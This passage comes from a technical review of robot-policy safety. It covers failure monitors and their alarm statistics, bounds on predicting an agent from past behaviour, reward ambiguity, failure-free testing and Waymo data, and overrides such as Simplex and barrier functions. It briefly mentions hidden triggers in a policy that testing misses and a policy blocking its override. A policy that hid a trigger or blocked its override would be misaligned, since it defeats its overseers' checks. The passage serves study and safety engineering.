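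The limit on false alarms didn't always hold either. The researchers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and then applied it to new ones. On three of the five benchmarks, SAFE raised an alarm in more successful runs than the limit allowed.

### When the conditions change

A canteen robot will meet new crockery, different lighting and unexpectedly worded instructions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such shifts. They added distracting objects to the scene, rephrased the instructions, ran the policy again under these conditions, and used the new runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. They then tested the monitor under stronger shifts, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and altered starting positions.

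The table gives F1, averaged over nine limits on false alarms from 10% to 90%. "Extra training only" means that the altered runs were used for training but not to set the threshold.

| Monitor | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess failure | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SAFECAST, extra training only | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
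| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

On the real robot with π0, both monitors had a lower F1 than guessing failure every time, which scores 0.73. Including unsuitable thresholds in the average doesn't fully explain this, because SAFECAST's best F1 at any single limit was 0.67. With a limit of 10%, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which a monitor with no false alarms would get only if it missed about 90% of failures.

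The comparison favors always guessing failure, because F1 gives no credit for leaving successful runs alone. That guess scores $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, so a score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. If 5% had failed, the same guess would have scored less than 0.10. It would also be useless in practice, since it would stop every run. But the result shows that SAFE missed most failures on a real robot in conditions new to it, and that training on altered scenes only partly fixed this.

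*SAFECAST* also gives ROC-AUC figures, such as 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST on the real π0. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated the area only over the range of false alarm rates that their chosen thresholds produced. This makes the area smaller than it would be over the full range, so a figure below 0.5 does not imply performance worse than chance. Always guessing failure gets exactly zero on this scale. The figures are not comparable with the 0.78 in *SAFE*.

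The monitor generally did worse when the researchers pooled changes of lighting, table texture and wording than when they used only extra objects and rephrased instructions. A monitor trained on simulated runs, with a threshold set on altered real ones, did better on the real robot than one that used only the smaller set of real runs, with an F1 of 0.52 compared with 0.48. The researchers say their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

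### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

The monitors so far look for signs of trouble in the present. *ReAP* adds an estimate of what the next actions will do. It has two parts:

- A detector reads the current camera images and gives a risk between 0 and 1. In training, its target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one.
- A predictor takes the detector's summary of the images and the actions the policy has just proposed. It forecasts what the summary will be after those actions, and the detector converts that forecast into a risk.

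The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. It needs the images and the proposed actions but not the policy's weights or activations, so an outside assessor could use it with less access than SAFE requires.

The proposed actions improve the forecast. For OpenVLA, replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67. With π0, a horizon of 10 steps gave the best timestep-wise accuracy, and longer horizons of 20 or 30 steps did slightly worse.

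Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, compared with 0.77 for FIPER and 0.70 for SAFE. Its advantage in timing is larger. The table shows results on LIBERO, with the time of each alarm measured relative to the estimated start of the failure, as a share of the run's length.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | Average alarm | Balanced accuracy | π0: failures caught (of 60) | Average alarm | Balanced accuracy |
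|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 61 | 8% before | 0.77 | 47 | 5% before | 0.87 |
| SAFE | 37 | 5% after | 0.69 | 51 | 2% after | 0.87 |
| FIPER | 51 | 49% after | 0.81 | 51 | 18% after | 0.87 |
| STAC | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 56 | 8% before | 0.58 |

A failed run lasts 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps for OpenVLA and 24 for π0. Whether that leaves enough time to stop depends on the robot arm. Most of the lead probably comes from the monitor having learned to recognise scenes that tend to end in failure. Forecasting the effects of the proposed actions can't account for most of it, since the predictor predicts only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for π0. The AI model's estimates of when failures began are also approximate, and a lead of 5% of the run could be within their error.

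In tests on a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. On the same tasks, SAFE scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68, and FIPER scored 0.51, 0.76 and 0.80. Each figure comes from 40 runs. The robot stacked the plates successfully in 75% of runs, so only about ten runs failed, and catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05. ReAP's lead of 0.01 over SAFE on that task is therefore too small to be meaningful, but its lead on the cubes is 0.12.

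Failures are still hard to predict on new tasks. When the researchers left three LIBERO tasks out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy on them was 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the next best monitor. They had set the thresholds using runs of the new tasks, and a robot doing a task for the first time wouldn't have such runs.

### Comparing two copies of a policy

Scattered action samples can mean that the policy has learned several good ways to do the task or that it hasn't learned what to do. FIPER uses entropy to try to distinguish these cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune two copies of the policy on the same data, each in a different random order. The copies should learn the same behavior, including the same alternatives, where data are plentiful, and are more likely to differ where data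 are scarce.

The method applies to policies that use flow matching. At each step from random noise to action chunk, the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and size of the next shift. The score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares the velocities of the two copies at the same points:

$$u(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1 - s_\ell}\,\big\lVert v^{(1)}(x_\ell, o) - v^{(2)}(x_\ell, o) \big\rVert^2$$

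$o$ is the observation, $x_\ell$ is the partly formed chunk at step $\ell$, and $s_\ell$ runs from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished chunk. The program averages the result over several starting noises and over which copy does the shifting. The weight $s/(1-s)$ comes from a theorem that, with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the weighted sum equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two copies' distributions of action chunks. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

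VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 across a simple pushing task, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, and three real tasks, 8 percentage points higher than the best of the other methods tested. VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two monitors that check only for unfamiliar images. That 81% and the balanced accuracy of 0.72 imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures.

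The score also gives a rough forecast before the robot moves. Across ten long LIBERO tasks, the policies tended to fail more often on those where the two copies disagreed more about the first images. The rank correlation between disagreement and failure was 0.71 for the policy SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM. An operator could use the score to decide which tasks to supervise, though a task can look familiar and still involve contact that the policy handles badly.

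On the real tasks, the standard version, which runs two copies, added 89 milliseconds per chunk and had a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Four copies raised this accuracy to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds. The fastest version replaces the second copy with a version of the original with random changes to its weights. It added 29 milliseconds and had a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

FIPER's action score and STAC scored 14 to 25 percentage points below the version that needs the least compute, which puts both near or below chance. But in FIPER's tests on two other real tasks, the action score alone reached 0.82 and 0.80. A monitor's published accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work with another policy and task. The teams that propose new monitors also run most of these comparisons, and each finds its own monitor best on average.

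### How many alarms are right

The monitor in the earlier canteen example catches 80% of failures and sounds in 10% of successes. With 50 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30% of its alarms are right. In general, the share is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $r$ is the share of failures caught and $f$ is the false alarm rate. The same monitor would be right 89% of the time if half of all runs failed, and only 7% of the time if one in a hundred did. As the robot improves, its alarms become less trustworthy even though nothing about the monitor has changed.

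Researchers usually test monitors on runs that fail far more often than a working robot should. The next table applies some measured rates to 1,000 runs with 50 failures. The ReAP rows use one test of 150 runs per policy, with a false alarm limit of 15% for each of ReAP's two parts.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
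| FIPER, separate thresholds | 91% | 35% | 46 | 333 | 12% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 36 | 152 | 19% |
| VFD | 63% | 19% | 32 | 181 | 15% |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | 83% | 28% | 41 | 266 | 13% |
| ReAP with π0 | 85% | 3% | 43 | 32 | 57% |

The false alarm rates for FIPER and VFD come largely from altered scenes and could be lower in a canteen that matched the calibration runs. The two ReAP rows differ mostly in false alarms, and that difference determines whether most of the alarms are correct. At this failure rate, a monitor that catches 80% of failures would need a false alarm rate of about 4% for half its alarms to be correct. Guaranteeing that rate with a conformal method would take at least 23 successful calibration runs, and conditions would have to stay the same.

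The absence of an alarm predicts success more reliably than an alarm predicts failure. In the original example, 865 runs finish without an alarm and ten of them fail, a failure rate of 1.2% compared with 5% for all runs. But if the robot clears 100 tables a day, it will still drop something without warning about once a day, and staff will respond to nine or ten false alarms. Slowing the arm for a few seconds may be a reasonable response to alarms that are usually wrong, but calling a member of staff each time probably isn't.

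## What past behaviour cannot reveal

An observer who infers a robot's goal from its motion and an engineer who sets an alarm threshold from past runs both rely on the future resembling the past. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much records of past behaviour still reveal once conditions change. It assumes an observer who has unlimited records of what an agent did and what happened next, but can't look inside the agent.

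Suppose canteen staff have used tablecloths only for large groups, and the robot has slowed down at those tables. The records of its behaviour would be the same whether it treats cloths or crowding as the cause of spills. If the manager now puts a cloth on every table, the robot will slow down everywhere if it treats cloths as the cause, but still only for large groups if it treats crowding as the cause.

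### An agent guided by an internal model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses its actions using an internal causal model, which is a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on unrecorded factors. The model gives the probability of an outcome when a variable happens to have some value, and also when someone sets it to that value, which the researchers write as $do(z)$. A "belief" is any probability calculated from the model. Since the model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, the word implies nothing about the agent's inner workings.

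The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, where utility $Y$ runs from 0 to 1. It is *grounded* if, for every available decision, its model gives each outcome the same probability as in the real training environment.

Many different models can meet this condition. For a change $\sigma$ and a situation $c$, the observer compares two decisions by the agent's preference gap:

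$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = E[\,Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c\,] - E[\,Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c\,]$$

If $\Delta_{d > d^*}$ is positive under every model that fits the records, the agent will not choose $d^*$. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if all but one can be ruled out. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee when the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

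### What the records can rule out

Theorem 1 covers a change that sets some variables $Z$ to a known value $z$. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{1 - p_d + q_d} \;-\; \frac{1 - p_{d^*} + q_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}}{1 - p_{d^*} + q_{d^*}} \;>\; 0$$

where $p_d$ is the share of training cases with decision $d$ in which $Z$ already had the value $z$, $q_d$ is the share in which the situation was also $c$, and $u_d$ is the average utility in the cases that meet both conditions. The first fraction is the lowest utility that any compatible model can assign to $d$, and the second is the highest that any can assign to $d^*$. If the inequality fails, there are two models that fit the records equally well and disagree about which decision is better.

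The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and on unrecorded patient characteristics. In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Among these patients, A worked half the time and B always worked. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1.

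The records don't establish that B is the right prediction, although it looks like the obvious one. Without the drug, 60% of patients would have had a blood pressure of 0, and there are no records of how these patients respond to either treatment after the drug has changed their blood pressure. A model in which all of them recover is therefore as compatible with the records as one in which none do.

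| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Training records, patients who have blood pressure 1 and recover | 20% | 40% |
| With the drug, according to one compatible model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, according to another | 80% | 40% |
| With the drug, full range over compatible models | 20–80% | 40–100% |

B's advantage over A could be as low as $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, and A's advantage over B could be as low as $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The records do narrow the range, since both bounds would be −1 without them.

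A little algebra shows how demanding the theorem is. Suppose that the situation $c$ adds no information beyond $z$, and that the new condition already held in a share $p$ of training cases whichever decision the agent took. Then $p_d$ and $q_d$ both equal $p$ for every decision, and the inequality becomes

$$u_d - u_{d^*} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the medical example $p$ is 0.4, so the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible because utility can't exceed 1. A difference above 0.25 is enough if $p$ is 0.8, and one above about 0.05 is enough if $p$ is 0.95. Records from a single setting can therefore exclude a decision only if the "new" condition already held in more than half of the old cases. If fewer than half the canteen's tables had cloths, no number of recorded lunches would be enough to exclude a decision.

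### Unspecified changes, and what narrows the range

The manager has a definite plan for the tablecloths. Theorem 3 instead covers an agent that is told that something about $Z$ has changed, but not how. In that case the observer can't exclude any decision in any situation, because the lower bound on the preference gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the records contain. A manufacturer that sends a robot to an unfamiliar building is often in a similar position, since it knows that the lighting and crockery will be different but not how.

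Data from the new setting can help predict an agent's behaviour even if they don't include the results of any decisions. Suppose the medical AI will treat older patients, and a survey shows that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, though nobody knows why. If the AI's model accounts for the survey, the lower bound on B's advantage for those patients rises from −1 to −0.55, while the bound on A's advantage stays at −1. The formula for this case, Theorem 4, is conservative, so it may understate how predictable the agent is.

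Observing the robot in several environments also tightens the bounds. Suppose the manager plans to install new lamps and higher tables, a combination that the robot has met in 36% of its runs. By the formula above, the manager can't rule anything out from the records. The manager then installs the lamps everywhere for a trial month, during which 90% of the robot's runs are at high tables. If the robot is also grounded in these conditions, a utility difference of just over 0.11 is enough to exclude the worse decision. This is a reason to test planned changes separately before combining them.

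Knowledge of cause and effect can help even more. If no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 would be representative of all patients. B would then work for everyone and A for half, so an agent whose model included this fact would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker assumption, that no hidden factor remains once the observer accounts for a third, measured variable.

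### How far the result reaches

The theorem describes the worst case over every model that fits the records, however contrived, and doesn't account for how likely each model is. A real agent's design and training may make some of these models very unlikely, so people may often predict its behaviour correctly even where the theorem offers no guarantee.

The assumptions about the agent are strong, and relaxing them widens the range further. The table gives the lower bounds for the medical example.

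| What the observer assumes | B's advantage over A | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the training environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Approximate knowledge, with probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues its own measure of health, which registers at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how the agent's goal relates to recovery | −1 | −1 |

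The researchers found the second row by random sampling, which can miss the extremes. An exact calculation gives −0.60 and −0.90.

They also consider an agent that reliably notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a margin $\lambda$. The left side of Theorem 1 must then exceed $\lambda$ instead of zero. With $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference in recorded utility needed to exclude a decision doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. An agent that follows fixed prohibitions regardless of utility would need a different analysis.

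The observer also needs records of every decision in every relevant situation, so a policy that always does the same thing leaves gaps. The bounds assume unlimited data and a causal model without feedback, but a robot works in a closed loop. An analyst could represent feedback by treating each time step as a separate set of variables, but would then need records for a vast number of combinations. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important.

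The theorem doesn't strictly apply to robots trained by imitation, because their policies need not compare outcomes at all. Engineers train most VLAs to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, an approach that, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), doesn't explicitly model how the environment behaves. An observer can infer even less from the past behaviour of such a robot, because the bounds rely on the agent choosing what its own model rates best. Without that assumption, any rule that matches the records could be the robot's policy, and two such rules can differ in every situation the records don't cover. The observer would need other evidence, such as tests in the new setting or experience of how similar networks cope with similar changes.

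An imitator might still acquire a world model even if nobody designed it to have one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and gives a method for recovering that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. An assessor who could give a robot many different goals and record its choices might therefore recover a world model that a bystander couldn't. But the best systems on the RoboDojo tasks fail about four times in five, so few of today's robots are likely to be general enough for the proof to apply.

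Someone who has the policy's weights is also better placed than Bellot and colleagues' observer, at least for the next action chunk, because they can give the policy an image of a table with a cloth instead of relying on records of its past behaviour.

Even an observer who knows an agent's planning procedure and world model may not be able to tell how much each contributes to the agent's poor performance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that in some cases no number of recorded episodes can settle this. The world model may be exactly right about everything the agent does, with all the uncertainty in actions it never tries.

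### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues' main results assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. By contrast, in research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, the observer usually knows how the environment works and wants to find the goal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why an observer can't work out a robot's rewards from its behaviour. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. These two ambiguities are mostly harmless in practice. The third, which is not, is that two substantially different goals can make the same actions optimal in every situation the observer has seen.

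Suppose the canteen robot earns one point for each dish or piece of trash it removes, and a second robot earns one point for each object of any kind. Every table in the records held only dishes and trash, so both robots have always made the same choices. Then a diner leaves a phone beside a plate. The first robot leaves the phone alone, and the second throws it in the trash. More records of tables with only dishes and trash would not have revealed this difference.

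The method described earlier for inferring a goal from motion partly avoids this problem by starting from a short list of possible goals. The written instruction isn't a reliable guide to what the robot will do either, since π0.5 nearly always completed its task even when the instruction included the words "do not".

Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an observer who only wants a policy that is optimal for the true reward can use any reward with the same optimal policies. The two canteen goals are interchangeable in this sense as long as nobody leaves anything else on a table. A safety assessor mainly needs to know whether they remain interchangeable where the robot will work.

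Changing the task can distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour in a single task. In the canteen, one table with a phone on it would be enough to tell them apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats an agent's reward as the sum of a known reward for the current task and a standing preference that it carries from task to task. It proves that two such preferences produce the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Any other difference would therefore show up in some task, though an assessor may not think of the right one.

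Comparing two agents can also help identify their reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents that share a reward but differ in how their actions affect the world or in how heavily they discount later rewards. For one simple class of control problems, observing two such agents can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If they don't differ in the right way, infinitely many rewards may still fit the behaviour of both.

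All these results assume that the agent acts optimally or nearly optimally. If a robot throws a phone in the trash, it may be pursuing the second goal, or it may have mistaken the phone for a wrapper.

### What a run of successes supports

An assessor can set aside the robot's goals and beliefs and simply count failures. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each run, and runs are independent, it completes $n$ runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

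$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on a robot's failure rate is about 1%. A robot that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate is high for a robot that clears 100 tables a day, since it means one failure a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, the robot would need about 109,000 runs without a failure, which would take three years. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a rate below 1% from 300 to about 470.

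Runs are often not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, points out that each job begins in the state the previous one left behind, so counting jobs separately understates the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues add that trials may share a setup or an operator. In the extreme case, whatever makes the robot succeed at one table also makes it succeed at every other table that day. Then 300 tables cleared over ten lunches might amount to only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26% instead of 1%.

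Measuring an ordinary success rate is easier than establishing that accidents are rare, but it still takes many trials. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that if a robot succeeds half the time, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials per task. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

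Better test designs reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a test that scores partial progress and stops once there is enough evidence. It needs 18 trials to establish a difference that would take 80 if each trial were scored only as a success or failure. Partial-progress scores are useful for comparing typical performance but less useful for predicting rare accidents, because a robot can score well in every trial and still knock over a glass once a year.

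These figures apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose 2% of situations in a canteen are of kinds that never occurred in the 300 runs, such as a child reaching under the arm. The robot could fail in all of them without changing the test results, which would bring its overall failure rate to about 3%. A policy can also contain a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour and that ordinary testing does not find.

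### The calculation for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If $R$ is the probability of driving a mile without a death and $C$ is the confidence required, the distance is

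$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

which gives 275 million miles without a single death at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths before the cars went on sale. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

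*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the formula above, and it does little to weaken the 8.8 billion figure, which assumes about 96 deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a level of confidence that other evidence already supports and makes cautious assumptions about the rest. In its example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million, provided that the earlier evidence is sound.

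Software updates are a more basic problem. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that the driverless taxi company Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. That estimate assumed 50,000 rides a week and, generously, that updates never introduce new defects.

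The fleet has grown much faster than that. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its current rate is more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so the total must have passed 275 million in July. The mileage alone doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

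The evidence is already strong for more common events, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted crashes that a person would typically report to police. The crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but varied from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

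A good record in a single city can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no crashes involving serious injury or death in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo's overall record covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it can't show how the cars would perform on an icy motorway.

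Waymo's totals combine many software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The totals show how the releases have performed on average, so applying them to the newest release means assuming that it is no worse than its predecessors. The same problem arises with a canteen robot. If its manufacturer updates the policy every month, each version clears about 3,000 tables before the next replaces it. Even a month without a failure would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which allows up to about three failures a month.

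## Using predictions in a safety assessment

A failure rate below 0.1% is of little use to an assessor until someone defines failure, because leaving a fork behind and hitting a diner in the face could both count as failing to clear the table. An assessor can rely on a prediction only if it is about a specific hazard, such as the gripper striking a diner's hand. The prediction also needs a stated time horizon, an error rate measured in the conditions where the robot will work, and enough lead time for someone to act.

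Few of the results so far meet all four conditions. A CLIPPER proof covers a specific hazard and time horizon, but holds only for a robot that matches its formulas. FIPER's alarms have measured error rates but no measured lead times. Waymo's crash record covers real streets and named events, but can't warn of a particular crash.

### Lead time and stopping time

The amount of warning needed depends on how fast the robot can stop. Suppose a person walks towards the canteen robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then slows at a constant rate and stops after another 0.4 seconds. The person walks 0.8 metres in that half second. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. The robot must therefore detect the person when they are at least 1.1 metres away.

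This is the protective separation distance, before any margins. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* is one of many robotics papers that break it into parts, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists them as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

where $S_h$ is the person's travel, $S_r$ the robot's travel before it reacts and $S_s$ its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor registers it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. In that paper's example $C$ is 8 cm and the other two margins are 2 cm each. Adding the same 12 cm here gives 1.22 metres.

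The calculation assumes that the robot and the person head straight for each other, so it requires no forecast of what either will do, and the result is the same for a VLA as for a hand-written program. The result does depend on the assumed speeds. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the half second instead of 0.8. The calculation ensures only that the arm has stopped before contact, so a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

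It also shows why the policy shouldn't be responsible for stopping the robot. π0 can execute half a second of commands without a new image. If the robot relied on π0 to detect the person, the robot and the person could both keep moving for another half second, which adds 1.3 metres to the distance needed. A monitor that takes 224 milliseconds to compute its score, as STAC did in one comparison, would add almost 0.6 metres.

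An alarm must also come early enough for the response to work. For this arm, that means at least half a second before contact, or perhaps ten seconds if the response is to call a member of staff. An average lead time can hide alarms that come too late. ReAP's average lead with π0 was 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds on a robot that runs at 20 steps per second. The average would be the same if half of the alarms came 2.4 seconds ahead and the other half came at the moment of contact. An assessor should instead ask what share of hazards the monitor flags at least half a second ahead. If it catches 80% of hazards and three quarters of those alarms are early enough, that share is 60%.

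### Keeping the robot slow near people

Speed and separation monitoring applies the stopping calculation continuously. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes industrial cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed when the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed increases linearly with the person's distance.

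*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the robot's maximum speed from the current separation $S$. If the robot brakes at a constant rate $a_s$ after a reaction time $T_r$, and the person approaches at speed $v_h$, solving the stopping calculation for the robot's speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(S - C)} - a_s T_r - v_h$$

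where $C$ now stands for all the margins together. The canteen robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. With margins of 12 cm, its limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 1.22 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.55 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.28 m/s |
| 0.28 m | 0 |

A speed that rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.28 metres to 1 metre per second at 1.22 metres stays below these limits at every distance in between, so the simpler rule is safe too.

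The table is bad news for a robot that clears tables while people are sitting at them. A diner's hand is often within 28 cm of the plate the robot wants, and then the arm may not approach at all. The usual alternative is power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it gentle. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the arm and the body part, the speed limit is

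$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

Suppose the force limit is 100 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the arm has an effective mass of 5 kg and the hand 0.6 kg. The arm may move at up to 0.61 metres per second, even right beside the hand. But the formula describes contact with a blunt surface, so it doesn't cover a gripper holding a fork or a bowl of hot soup.

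Separation monitoring fails when the sensor misses someone. A horizontal scanner near the floor detects a diner's legs but not an arm stretched across the table. Monitoring can also fail when the robot takes longer to stop than the calculation assumes, for example because it is carrying a full washing-up bin. Neither problem depends on the policy, so engineers can test for both without knowing how the policy works.

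### Overriding the policy

Separation monitoring is one of several designs that make an unpredictable policy tolerable by limiting what it can do. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) also uses mechanisms that operate around a policy to improve reliability, but they are mostly meant to make the robot succeed more often.

In an arrangement called Simplex, the policy drives only while a simple backup controller could still bring the robot to safety. A small program checks this many times a second and switches to the backup in time. For the canteen robot's wheels, the backup could be a brake. At 1 metre per second, with the reaction and braking times above, the robot needs 0.3 metres to stop. The program therefore applies the brake when the distance to an obstacle falls to 0.3 metres plus the distance the robot travels between checks. Engineers only have to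 verify the brake and the checking program, however many weights the policy has.

Simplex depends on a reliable backup, correct position measurements and a policy that cannot block the switch. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the policy. A robot that has braked in front of a chair still detects the chair, so the policy may well issue the same command as before, and the robot could keep braking and restarting in the same place.

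A shield intervenes in individual actions and otherwise leaves the policy in control. How well it protects depends on its rule, and the example rule for XPOMCP's shield still allowed the robot to go fast at a collision risk of 11%. A shield also needs at least one safe action to be available at every moment.

Robot arms move continuously, so their shields often use a control barrier function. This is a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The program changes the policy's command as little as possible while ensuring that

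$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The closer the robot is to danger, the lower the speed at which it is allowed to approach. This condition is stricter than the one in Nagumo's theorem, which applies only at the boundary of the safe set.

Let $h$ be the arm's distance to the diner minus a minimum of 0.2 metres, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. If the diner sits still, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second from 0.7 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.3 metres away. If the diner instead moves towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from 0.7 metres away, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second, because the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. If another diner is behind the arm, no command satisfies the conditions for both diners, and the guarantee no longer holds.

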